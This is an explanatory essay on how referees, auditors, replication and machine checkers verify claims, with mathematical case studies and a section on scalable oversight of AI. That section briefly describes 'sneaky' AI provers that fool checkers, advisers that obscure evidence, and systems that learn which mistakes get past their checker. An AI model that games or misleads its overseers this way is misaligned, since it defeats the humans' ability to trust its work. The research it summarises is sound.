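# How human institutions check proofs, accounts and experiments, and what they show about checking AI

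## Checking claims you could not have produced yourself

A checking institution is a way of deciding whether to accept a claim when the person making it knows more than the person judging it. Journals send a new proof to referees, most of whom would not have found it themselves. Investors rely on accounts prepared by a company's own managers, and on an auditor who saw a fraction of the transactions behind them. Scientists who doubt a published experiment can run it again, and for some decades mathematicians have been able to use a computer program to check every step of a proof. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same difficulty, since a system can produce a proof, a program or advice that its users could not have written and may be unable to follow.

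All of these cases involve a prover and a checker. The *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the *checker* decides whether to accept the claim. Either can be a person, an institution or a program. A company filing its accounts is a prover, and so is a language model answering a medical question. A prover may be dishonest or fail to prove its claim.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

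A weaker checker can be useful because, for many problems, finding an answer takes far more work than confirming one. If judging a claim took the same skill as producing it, only someone who could have written a proof would be competent to referee it.

The number 8,051 is not prime. Someone testing this by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would not find a factor until the twenty-third prime, 83, while someone given the factors 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication. The difference in work is trivial for a number this small. For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors in general, but multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second. This is why Maths Careers, a website for students, uses factorisation as its typical example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Similarly, filling in a sudoku can take an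 evening, but checking it only requires looking at the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks and confirming that the original clues are still in place.

In both cases the prover supplies the claim along with what computer scientists call a witness or certificate. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which return a witness with every answer so that a separate checker can test the answer against it. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Division confirms that 18 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. So the program also returns the integers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. The user can check this without knowing how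 the program found the two integers.

Nobody knows whether every problem whose answers are easy to check (the class NP) is also easy to solve (the class P). This is the P versus NP question, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin formulated independently in 1971. Many problems look much harder to solve than to check, but, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* explains, no one has proved that any of them is.

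### Where the advantage disappears

A small change in a claim can make it much harder to check. It takes a minute to check that one filled sudoku grid is valid. But the claim that no sudoku with only sixteen clues has a unique solution covers every possible sixteen-clue puzzle, and nobody seems to have found a short proof of it. McGuire (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, tested it by exhaustive computer search. A team in Graz had earlier needed a distributed search just to rule out eleven clues. *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026) gives the minimum of 17 as an established fact, but anyone who wants to confirm it still has to repeat the search or trust the program that ran it.

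A prover and a checker can sometimes shift work between them. Some programs test whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. If the answer is yes, the assignment itself is the evidence, but showing that no assignment works requires a proof. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes how early formats for these proofs made them very easy to check but much harder to produce, while most modern formats make them easy to produce but harder to check.

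Outside mathematics, there may be no witness to check. A paper about an experiment describes measurements, and the description could read the same whether or not anyone made them. The difference in effort between writing papers and checking them makes this worse. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, whereas someone has to apply a better verification method to each paper separately.

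How strong the checker must be also depends on why the prover goes wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model's disagreement with another's answer as a sign of error. On multiple-choice exam questions, a second model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, with a correlation of 0.63 between the capability gap and detection quality. That makes sense, since a checker that does not know the fact either will struggle to notice a wrong answer. Trivia and exam questions are very different from research, so the result is best taken as a reason to ask what kind of mistake one is looking for.

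Checking a claim also depends on who selects the evidence. In a set-up that AI researchers call consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges made more mistakes under consultancy than when two advisers argued opposite sides. With human advisers, many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

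### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it does not accept false claims, or does so only with a stated small probability, and *complete* if it accepts true claims that come with proper evidence. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a referee can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

The probabilistic version comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In their model, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an honest checker whose computing power is limited. Completeness only concerns a prover who follows the rules, while soundness has to hold against every prover, including one who will try anything to get a false claim accepted.

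A classroom example shows that a weak checker can verify a claim about something she cannot see. A colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly, so a true claim always passes the test (perfect completeness). If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and the chance that he guesses right twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ. The coin toss must be secret, because a friend who saw the result could answer correctly every time even if the balls were the same colour.

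Hardly any checkers outside computer science come with a figure like that. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which trained language models as provers and verifiers, treats perfect soundness and completeness as impractical for neural networks. It instead compares checkers by how well they withstand a variety of attacks. This comparison covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

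### What a pass is worth

Suppose a checker has just accepted a claim. How likely is the claim to be true? Soundness and completeness do not settle this, because the answer also depends on how many of the submitted claims were true to begin with. Let *p* be the share of submitted claims that are true, *c* the rate at which the checker accepts true claims, and *e* the rate at which it accepts false ones. Then

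probability that an accepted claim is true = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The top line counts the true claims that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through. (It is a case of Bayes' theorem.)

A checker with *c* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05 accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If it checks 1,000 claims and half are true, it accepts on average 475 true claims and 25 false ones, so an accepted claim has a 95% chance of being true. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, the same checker with the same error rates accepts on average 9.5 true claims and 49.5 false ones, so an accepted claim has about a 16% chance of being true.

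A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *c*/*e*, which here is 19. That is plenty when the odds start at 1 to 1, but when they start at 1 to 99, getting back to 95% would require cutting *e* to about 0.0005, so that the checker passes only about one false claim in 2,000. Lower completeness weakens a pass far less. If a checker rejects half of all true claims and *e* stays at 0.05, a claim that passes is still 91% likely to be true when *p* is 0.5, though this strictness harms the people whose correct work is rejected.

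A second check helps a great deal, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

| Share of claims true | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% |

The share of attempts that are correct before screening is sometimes low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a semi-autonomous screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The screening flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders checked 200 of them and found 63 (32%) correct and 13 meaningful. If there was one attempt per problem and the screening kept 95% of the correct solutions, then about 10% of the attempts were correct and the screening let through about 23% of the wrong ones.

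Human referees do not look much better on the measurements that exist. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which experimenters planted flaws in manuscripts, and reviewers noticed only about 25% to 33% of them. If we therefore assume that a single referee passes a paper with one serious error 70% of the time, and *c* stays at 0.95, a pass raises the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to 58%. (Gusev and Bernal Neira found few comparable measurements for proofs, so these figures may be quite wrong for mathematics.) If journals in some fields nevertheless publish mostly sound work, a good part of the explanation must be that *p* is high because authors check their own work before they submit it, knowing they will have to answer for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that researchers whose AI agents produce more than they can read no longer do this check. In that case *p* falls,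 and a pass becomes weaker evidence that a paper is sound, even if the referees are as good as before.

Independence is also harder to get than the table suggests. The same paper cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. The formula also treats *e* as a fixed property of the checker, but a prover can raise it by learning which mistakes get through. This may happen when developers train a system against its own checker.

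### Why AI developers care

Developers expect the provers they are building to become more capable than the people and programs that check them. Researchers call the task of checking such systems scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation being assessed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) works on one possible approach, a training game meant to produce a prover whose reasoning a less capable model can reliably verify. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* counts such a game as successful only if the prover always gives correct and convincing solutions and no "sneaky" prover from the same family of models can fool the checker into accepting a wrong one. These conditions are completeness and soundness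 again, with soundness limited to one family of provers. If the training worked, people could rely on a system's proofs or code because of the evidence, without first having to trust the system. That might still not be enough, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a prover can say only true things and still steer the overseer's conclusion by how it frames them.

### Four institutions and five questions

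People have much longer experience with checks they devised themselves. In *refereeing*, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists, who read it and advise whether to publish it. These referees are usually unpaid. They judge whether the argument convinces them and seldom write out every step.

In *machine checking*, an author writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows a fixed logical rule. A program can check much longer proofs than a reader can. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Lean's checker accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with roughly 17 million lines, too many for any person to digest.

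In *auditing*, an outside accountant tests a sample of a company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead their users. The company normally pays the accountant's fee.

In *replication*, scientists repeat a study and collect new data to see whether its result recurs. A referee, by contrast, mostly works from what the prover supplied.

Five questions bring out how these institutions differ, and each of them bears on how far one should trust a pass.

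1. What does the prover submit? It may be a complete argument, a set of summary figures, or a report of something that happened in a laboratory. The less of the evidence arrives, the more the checker has to take on trust.
2. What does the checker examine? Often it is much less than the whole. An auditor samples, and a referee may skim a routine lemma; Lean's checker goes through every step of the formal proof and none of the prose around it.
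3. What does a pass mean? When Lean accepts a proof, the acceptance concerns the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem that the author had in mind. An auditor's favourable opinion leaves room for errors below a certain size.
4. Who bears the cost of an error? Frequently it is neither the prover nor the checker. Shareholders lose money on false accounts, and mathematicians lose years of work that they built on a false theorem, while the referee who passed it may lose very little and so has less reason to look hard.
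5. How do people correct errors later? A mediocre checker is tolerable if mistakes soon come to light, and sometimes they do not. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010 and came into wide use; as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, thirteen years went by before anyone found the gap in its proof.

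## How referees check a mathematical proof

A mathematician with a new theorem usually posts the paper on a public preprint server and submits it to one journal. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, studied what happens next using 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and 100 referee reports.

### From submission to verdict

Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* reports that editors at the top journals first ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether a result matters, and look for someone to check the proof only if the answer is favourable. The person who checks it is often younger. One editor explained that older mathematicians who can see how to prove a lemma tend to move on without reading the paper's proof.

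Most papers have only one referee who checks correctness. Editors told Greiffenhagen that reading a proof takes too much work to ask two people to do it, and that in some subjects perhaps five people in the world could follow every detail. An editor may ask the author to name someone who has already read the paper closely. Editors regard correctness as objective enough for the author's friend to judge, though they would not accept a friend's view of the paper's importance. Asking a friend saves effort, but a friend who has discussed the proof with the author may have picked up the author's blind spots.

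Referees get few instructions beyond a deadline. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee should be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate, but the guidelines don't specify how much of it to read. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked 27 journal editors how much a referee should check, and 13 replied. Six thought referees should check all proofs in detail, five thought they should check some, and two did not choose. One of the six added that he was happy when he found a referee who checked some.

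The same editors allowed referees about 14 weeks on average for a 20-page paper. Their estimates of how many hours a referee should spend checking correctness in that time ranged from 5 to 80, and many declined to give one because papers differ so much. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, though one recalled doing nothing else for six weeks.

The referee sends the editor a report, which the author sees without the referee's name. The report certifies very little. Some referees write that they have read the paper and that everything in it is correct, others that they found no mistakes, and others that they did not check everything but are comfortable with the overall structure. Readers of the published paper never learn which kind of report it received. If a thin report arrives after a long wait, an editor may publish the paper anyway, and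 one editor admitted to doing so "grudgingly" most of the time.

All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the main responsibility for correctness on the author, who knows the paper far better than anyone else. But some younger mathematicians apparently hesitate to build on their own theorem until a journal has accepted it. They are then relying on a referee who expects the author to have made sure the proof is correct.

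### What referees actually read

Most referees look for the outline of the argument and then for the place where the difficulty must lie, rather than reading from the first line to the last. An expert who has tried the problem often knows in advance where that place is. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because that was where "the action has to be". Another had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and simply believed the second.

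This is a sensible way to spend ten hours. If one obstacle has blocked a proof for decades, a wrong proof will probably fail there. But the method is unlikely to catch a slip in a routine lemma, and authors, like referees, are least careful about the steps they find obvious.

Referees also compare the result with what they already know, and become suspicious if it looks too strong or if the author's techniques have never been powerful enough to prove that kind of theorem. A sudden drop in detail can also be a warning. In interviews with seven mathematicians, summarised by Greiffenhagen, Andersen likewise found that referees do not usually check every detail, and that they save close reading for results that look surprising or suspicious.

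The author's name also matters, since referees can see it in most mathematics journals. They give an established author the benefit of the doubt, though only in the area where the author has a record, and they read a recent PhD student's work more closely. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* offers some experimental support. In that study, nine mathematicians read arguments supposedly written by either colleagues or undergraduates, and they evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. A good record does make a proof more likely to be right, but when referees rely on it, their approval partly repeats what the editor already knew from the author's name.

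### Watching mathematicians check

People's accounts of how they read may not match what they do. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight short arguments in number theory, which none of them specialised in. Four arguments were supposedly students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. The other four were harder, of the kind an expository journal might receive.

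Seven of the eight began with the structure, asking what the argument assumed and whether those assumptions suited the type of proof. They then went through it line by line. Between them they met 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about 6. That left 77 where they hesitated and then found a reason to accept:

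| What persuaded the mathematician | Assertions |
|---|---|
| An informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| A short proof of the missing step | 15 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

The use of examples is surprising, because no number of examples proves a general statement. One mathematician wanted to know whether a perfect square can leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. He squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and correctly accepted that it cannot. But the same method could have led him to accept that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, which is true for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39 but false for 40, where the value is 41 × 41. In 7 of the 19 cases, the mathematician did better, noticing that the reasoning for the example would work for every other number too. In two cases a single example was enough.

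One of the harder arguments was a correct proof that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had already published. Four of the eight accepted it, and four could not settle one of its steps. They had at most 45 minutes for all the harder arguments and were working outside their own fields, so this is weak evidence about how specialists perform. It does show that incompleteness is a problem as well as unsoundness, because a competent reader can fail to confirm a correct proof.

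Eye-tracking can show how people read proofs without relying on their own accounts. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock, in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* (2012), recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year undergraduates as they judged short purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were trying to work out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. So experts do look closely at individual steps, at least on a short text, but a referee with a 50-page paper has to decide which steps to examine this closely.

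### Do mathematicians agree on what passes?

The most disputed argument in Weber's study was a student's five-line proof. The student went straight from *n* × *n* being a multiple of 3 to concluding that *n* is too. The step is valid, because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student did not mention this fact. All eight mathematicians saw how to fill the gap, but they disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. Five called the proof invalid, with reservations, because they did not know whether the student's course had already covered the missing fact.

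In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. This much larger group showed the same kind of split, disagreeing substantially about whether the proof was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, but most of the latter kept their view after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

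Mathematicians judge typical proofs consistently. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. Nearly all of them agreed about the typical proofs by standard methods (above 98%, according to Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021), but they split over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. The calculus argument may have been unusually borderline.

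Geist and colleagues tried to measure agreement among working referees. Because journals seldom use more than one referee per paper, the researchers studied conferences, which use several. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, one mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. But these scores measure agreement on whether to accept or reject a paper, which depends on importance as well as correctness. Two referees who both skip a faulty lemma can still agree perfectly. Löwe has since argued that agreement between raters cannot show whether mathematics is exceptional.

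### What a second referee adds

Suppose a referee catches 60% of fatal errors, meaning errors that leave the theorem unproved, and misses the other 40%. (The 60% is only for illustration, and is about twice the rate reviewers achieved in the trials with planted errors.) If a second referee is equally good and the two miss errors independently, 16% of fatal errors will get past both (0.4 × 0.4).

Referees aren't independent just because they never speak to each other. An error that is hard for one specialist to see is usually hard for the next. Suppose half of fatal errors are easy to see and each referee catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each referee catches 30%. Each referee still catches 60% overall, but two referees together miss 1% of the easy errors (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the subtle ones (0.7 × 0.7), or 25% of all fatal errors. If they have exactly the same blind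 spots, the second referee adds nothing and 40% get through.

An editor can also do better than 16% by choosing referees with different strengths. Suppose a paper uses both algebra and analysis, with fatal errors equally likely in each. One referee is an algebraist who catches 90% of the algebraic errors and 30% of the analytic ones, and the other is an analyst with the opposite rates. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the errors of each kind. This is a reason to ask for a referee from each subfield when a paper combines methods, as editors sometimes do. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) gives a similar reason why many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. Experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes it less likely that the proof contains a serious one.

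### The gap in Wiles's proof

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for over 350 years. The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided his manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees, far more than an ordinary paper gets.

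One of them was Nick Katz, Wiles's colleague at Princeton, who spent the summer going through his chapter line by line with another mathematician, Luc Illusie. Katz emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step, and Wiles answered most of these questions easily. In late August, Katz sent one that Wiles could not answer. Wiles's strategy depended on an upper bound for the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and he had extended a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach to get that bound. The extension did not work as generally as the proof required.

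Katz had already heard this material earlier that year, in a course of lectures that Wiles gave partly so that Katz could check the argument. As Greiffenhagen notes, Katz missed the problem then. He caught it only when he had to account for each line.

In December 1993 Wiles publicly acknowledged a problem in the proof. He worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 he realised that an approach he had abandoned years earlier, based on Iwasawa theory, could replace the faulty part. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the corrected proof in 1995 in two papers, one of them written with Taylor.

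Referees' objections often begin with a step they cannot follow. Greiffenhagen found that referees seldom come across a plain mistake. Instead they report a gap, frequently without knowing how serious it is, and the author usually fills it with a few more lines. Sometimes filling it opens another gap elsewhere. Occasionally the two sides get stuck because the author is sure of the proof and the referee can neither follow it nor find an error. One editor could not understand why nobody would give an opinion on a paper. When he asked someone at a party, he learned that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

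### Voevodsky's error

Wiles accepted within months that his proof had a gap. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, took about fifteen years to accept that one of his published theorems was false.

Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published the theorem in 1991. It concerned the shapes studied in topology, where two shapes count as the same, roughly, if one can be continuously deformed into the other. Mathematicians can try to describe such a shape algebraically by recording its points, the paths between points, the deformations between paths, and so on. The algebra is much easier to handle if it is "strict", meaning that the rules for combining these pieces hold exactly, not just up to a further deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a strict version could describe every shape.

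In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that it could not. His counterexample was the ordinary two-dimensional sphere. An operation called the Whitehead product combines two-dimensional information about a shape into three-dimensional information. For the sphere the result is not zero, but Simpson argued that in any strict description it would have to be zero.

Voevodsky told the story in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not found the faulty step in their proof, so an outsider could not tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. Both authors also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed the authors about it, and Voevodsky went on believing it until the autumn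 of 2013.

A referee had missed the error, and publishing a counterexample did not settle whether the theorem was true. Someone had to check Simpson's argument too, and few people had much reason to spend months on it. Anyone who knew the specialists could learn that the theorem was in doubt, but a student who found it in a library would have seen an ordinary published result.

The same essay describes another of Voevodsky's errors, in a paper from the early 1990s on which he and others had built a good deal of later work. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars without noticing the mistake, which was in a lemma. He found it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be fixed, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications.

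### How many published proofs are wrong?

Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of published papers thoroughly enough to estimate how many contain errors. The best-known figure comes from Philip Davis, who reported in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers were flawed. Maurice Lecat's 1935 catalogue lists about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but we can't calculate an error rate from a list of known errors without knowing how many papers were examined. The editors in Geist and colleagues' survey estimated that on average 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness (61% at the top journals and 43% at the middling ones). Those estimates are impressions from a handful of people, and they reflect how carefully referees check more than how many errors they catch.

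Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees believed that serious mistakes in the literature are rare, and said that referees rarely find fatal ones. The second observation is only weak evidence for the first. Referees who find fatal errors in three submissions out of a hundred have missed them in two others if they catch 60% of such errors, and in seven others if they catch 30%. A journal could estimate the catch rate from the overlap between the errors that two referees find, but only if it regularly used two per paper.

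Later discoveries of mistakes are also an uneven guide. Mistakes usually come to light when someone tries to use a result, and authors often find their own. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees discovered a fatal mistake in his paper while correcting the printer's proofs, after the referee had passed it. Another watched a doctoral student present a thesis result that could not be true. It rested on a published paper that contained an error. Widely used papers therefore get much more checking than papers nobody reads, although, as with Voevodsky's lemma, a mistake can survive years of heavy use.

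The answer also depends on what counts as a serious error. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs whose plan was robust enough for them to be repaired, and accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. The essayist Gwern, in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks and ability to defend*, suggests that faulty proofs of true theorems are perhaps the most common kind. That seems plausible, since mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem before they can prove it. Referees use the same reasons to judge whether a result looks right. If Gwern is right, refereeing may be better at keeping out false theorems than bad proofs.

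## The argument that proofs are accepted through a social process

A referee who spends ten hours on a paper and skips the routine lemmas gives readers only modest grounds for believing it, yet mathematicians are very confident in most of the theorems they use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a theorem earns this confidence by surviving years in which other people read its proof, retell it and use the result. The three were computer scientists criticizing program verification, the practice of proving by formal logic that a program does what its specification requires. They thought verifications could never earn belief in the same way.

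### The argument

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had presented an earlier version at a conference in 1977. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mathematicians do not publish formal derivations. A published proof is an argument addressed to other people, and for almost all theorems nobody has written out every logical step or ever will.
2. A published proof raises confidence only a little. Belief in a theorem grows as people read it, discuss it, put it in their own words, teach it, generalise it, use it and connect it with other results.
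3. Program verifications are long, dull and tied to one program, so nobody reads them, and nobody retells, generalises or reuses them.
4. Therefore verifications cannot earn trust in the way that theorems do.

Premises 1 and 2 describe mathematics, so someone can accept both without concluding anything about software. The 1979 article went further than this conclusion and predicted that verification was "bound to fail". That prediction assumes that only a community of readers can give people good reason to trust a long derivation, which the article hardly defends. It says that people who believe an undigested verification do so "as a pure act of faith", and most of the dispute since then has been about whether that is right.

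The paper's evidence about mathematics came mostly from stories. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Then a third group obtained the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. According to the paper's 1977 version, one of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics. Confidence shifted because another group had reached the same answer independently, although nobody had found a faulty line in either of the original proofs.

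The main example of a result gaining belief is forcing, a technique Paul Cohen invented in the 1960s to show that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle certain questions. Few logicians understood it at first. Others restated it in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas and found new uses for it. By 1976 it was essential to half the papers in a random selection from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

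De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and, a few hours later, gets back a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". He cannot read the verification, and no colleague would want to. Verifications of other programs are of little use to him, and changing one line of his own program might mean starting again. De Millo and colleagues wrote that "no community could develop". They had been more hopeful in the conference version, where they ended the introduction by saying that social mechanisms might yet make verification more like real mathematics.

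### How much a theorem gains from use

Repeated use plausibly builds confidence in a theorem, but how much depends on how likely each use is to expose a mistake. Suppose a theorem starts with a 90% chance of being true, and each use of a false theorem has a 5% chance of exposing the mistake. A false theorem then has about an 8% chance of going undetected through fifty uses (0.95⁵⁰), and a theorem with no mistake exposed after fifty uses is about 99% likely to be true. If the chance of exposure is only 0.5% per use, fifty uses without an exposed mistake raise the probability that the theorem is true from 90% to about 92%.

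People who cite a theorem without reading its proof are probably closer to the second case. Every application of Voevodsky's faulty lemma, for instance, needed only a weaker version that was true. So heavy use may show that the commonly used part of a theorem is right without revealing an error elsewhere in it.

### Replies about mathematics

In November 1979, Communications of the ACM published eleven letters about the article under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Nine broadly supported it. One manager thanked the journal for explaining why he did not need to look into formal proofs of his programs.

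Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote one of the two hostile letters. He attacked the claim that social acceptance is what matters in mathematics (premise 2). He wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not "to be decided by a general election". This is true, but De Millo and colleagues had described how people become confident in a theorem, and they agreed that believing a theorem means believing that a formal derivation exists in principle. Lamport's practical proposal is harder to answer. He wanted the journal to require anyone publishing a program to convince readers that it was correct, just as mathematicians have to convince one another. This is compatible with the first two premises, since the proofs could be informal.

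In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni challenged the distinction that premise 1 draws between published proofs and formal derivations. He argued that an ordinary proof *indicates* a derivation, roughly as a sketch map indicates a route. This would explain why mathematicians who have never met usually agree about whether a proof works, while people in most other fields go on disagreeing. His critics asked how a derivation that nobody has seen could explain anyone's agreement. Formalisation projects now give Azzouni some support, because people who try to write formal versions of accepted proofs have often succeeded. But they have to make many choices, and two teams could produce quite different derivations from the same paper, so it is not obvious which one the paper indicated.

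De Millo and colleagues also thought that derivations were impossibly long. They cited an estimate that deriving one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even with set theory and elementary analysis taken for granted. W. D. Maurer, who wrote the other hostile letter, replied that a formal proof can rely on theorems that people have already checked, as an ordinary proof does. He thought the formal detail would then make a proof ten to a hundred times longer, which would be tedious for a person to check but trivial for a computer. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* took 1,907 pages of formulas to cover elementary mathematics. Maurer calculated that a 1970s computer could check them all in under two hours.

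He was right about the length. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem that range from 30,000 to 75,000 lines. They still accept premise 2. They see mathematics as a social activity that can include formal checking. They follow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in suggesting that proofs have always both certified that a statement is true and explained why. A computer can do the certifying while people look for an explanation. They also warn against publishing only proofs that pass a checker, because wrong proofs can lead to useful work. Per Martin-Löf's mistaken proof about one logical system led to Jean-Yves Girard's system F, which became important in the theory of programming languages.

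### Replies about programs

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, responded to the conference version with a note calling it a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. He objected to premise 3. He agreed that long formal proofs convince nobody, but he thought programmers could avoid them by developing a program and its proof together and keeping both short. That is good advice for an algorithm, but De Millo and colleagues were more concerned with the software that businesses run. They gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, all of which a program would have to handle however elegantly it was written.

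Maurer denied that verifications are always dull. He described visiting a colleague who could not work out why an eleven-line sorting program ever stopped. Maurer had driven about a mile down the interstate when he thought of the answer, and he turned back to tell his colleague. De Millo and colleagues replied that this story helped their case. They said the sorting program was compact and interesting, and doubted that Maurer would have turned back for a report-writing program in somebody's accounting package.

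His better reply challenged the assumption that a derivation needs readers. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces from a program, yet programmers trust the compiler, and he hoped that people could come to trust verifiers in the same way. Trust in compilers comes from using them constantly and noticing when they fail, not from reading their output. If that is reasonable for compilers, the unreadable 20,000 lines in the story about the programmer are not a decisive objection, because what matters is how often the verifier has been wrong.

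The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In his view, neither social acceptance nor a lack of readers affects whether a proof is valid, so the comparison in premises 2 and 3 is irrelevant. He thought the real limit was that a running program is a physical process. Logic can show that an algorithm has some property, but only observation can show that a particular machine will execute it correctly. Fetzer was right that no proof rules out a faulty chip, but engineers still calculate the load on a bridge despite facing the same limit. His point applies less to mathematics, where the computer only checks the proof and the theorem is not about the machine.

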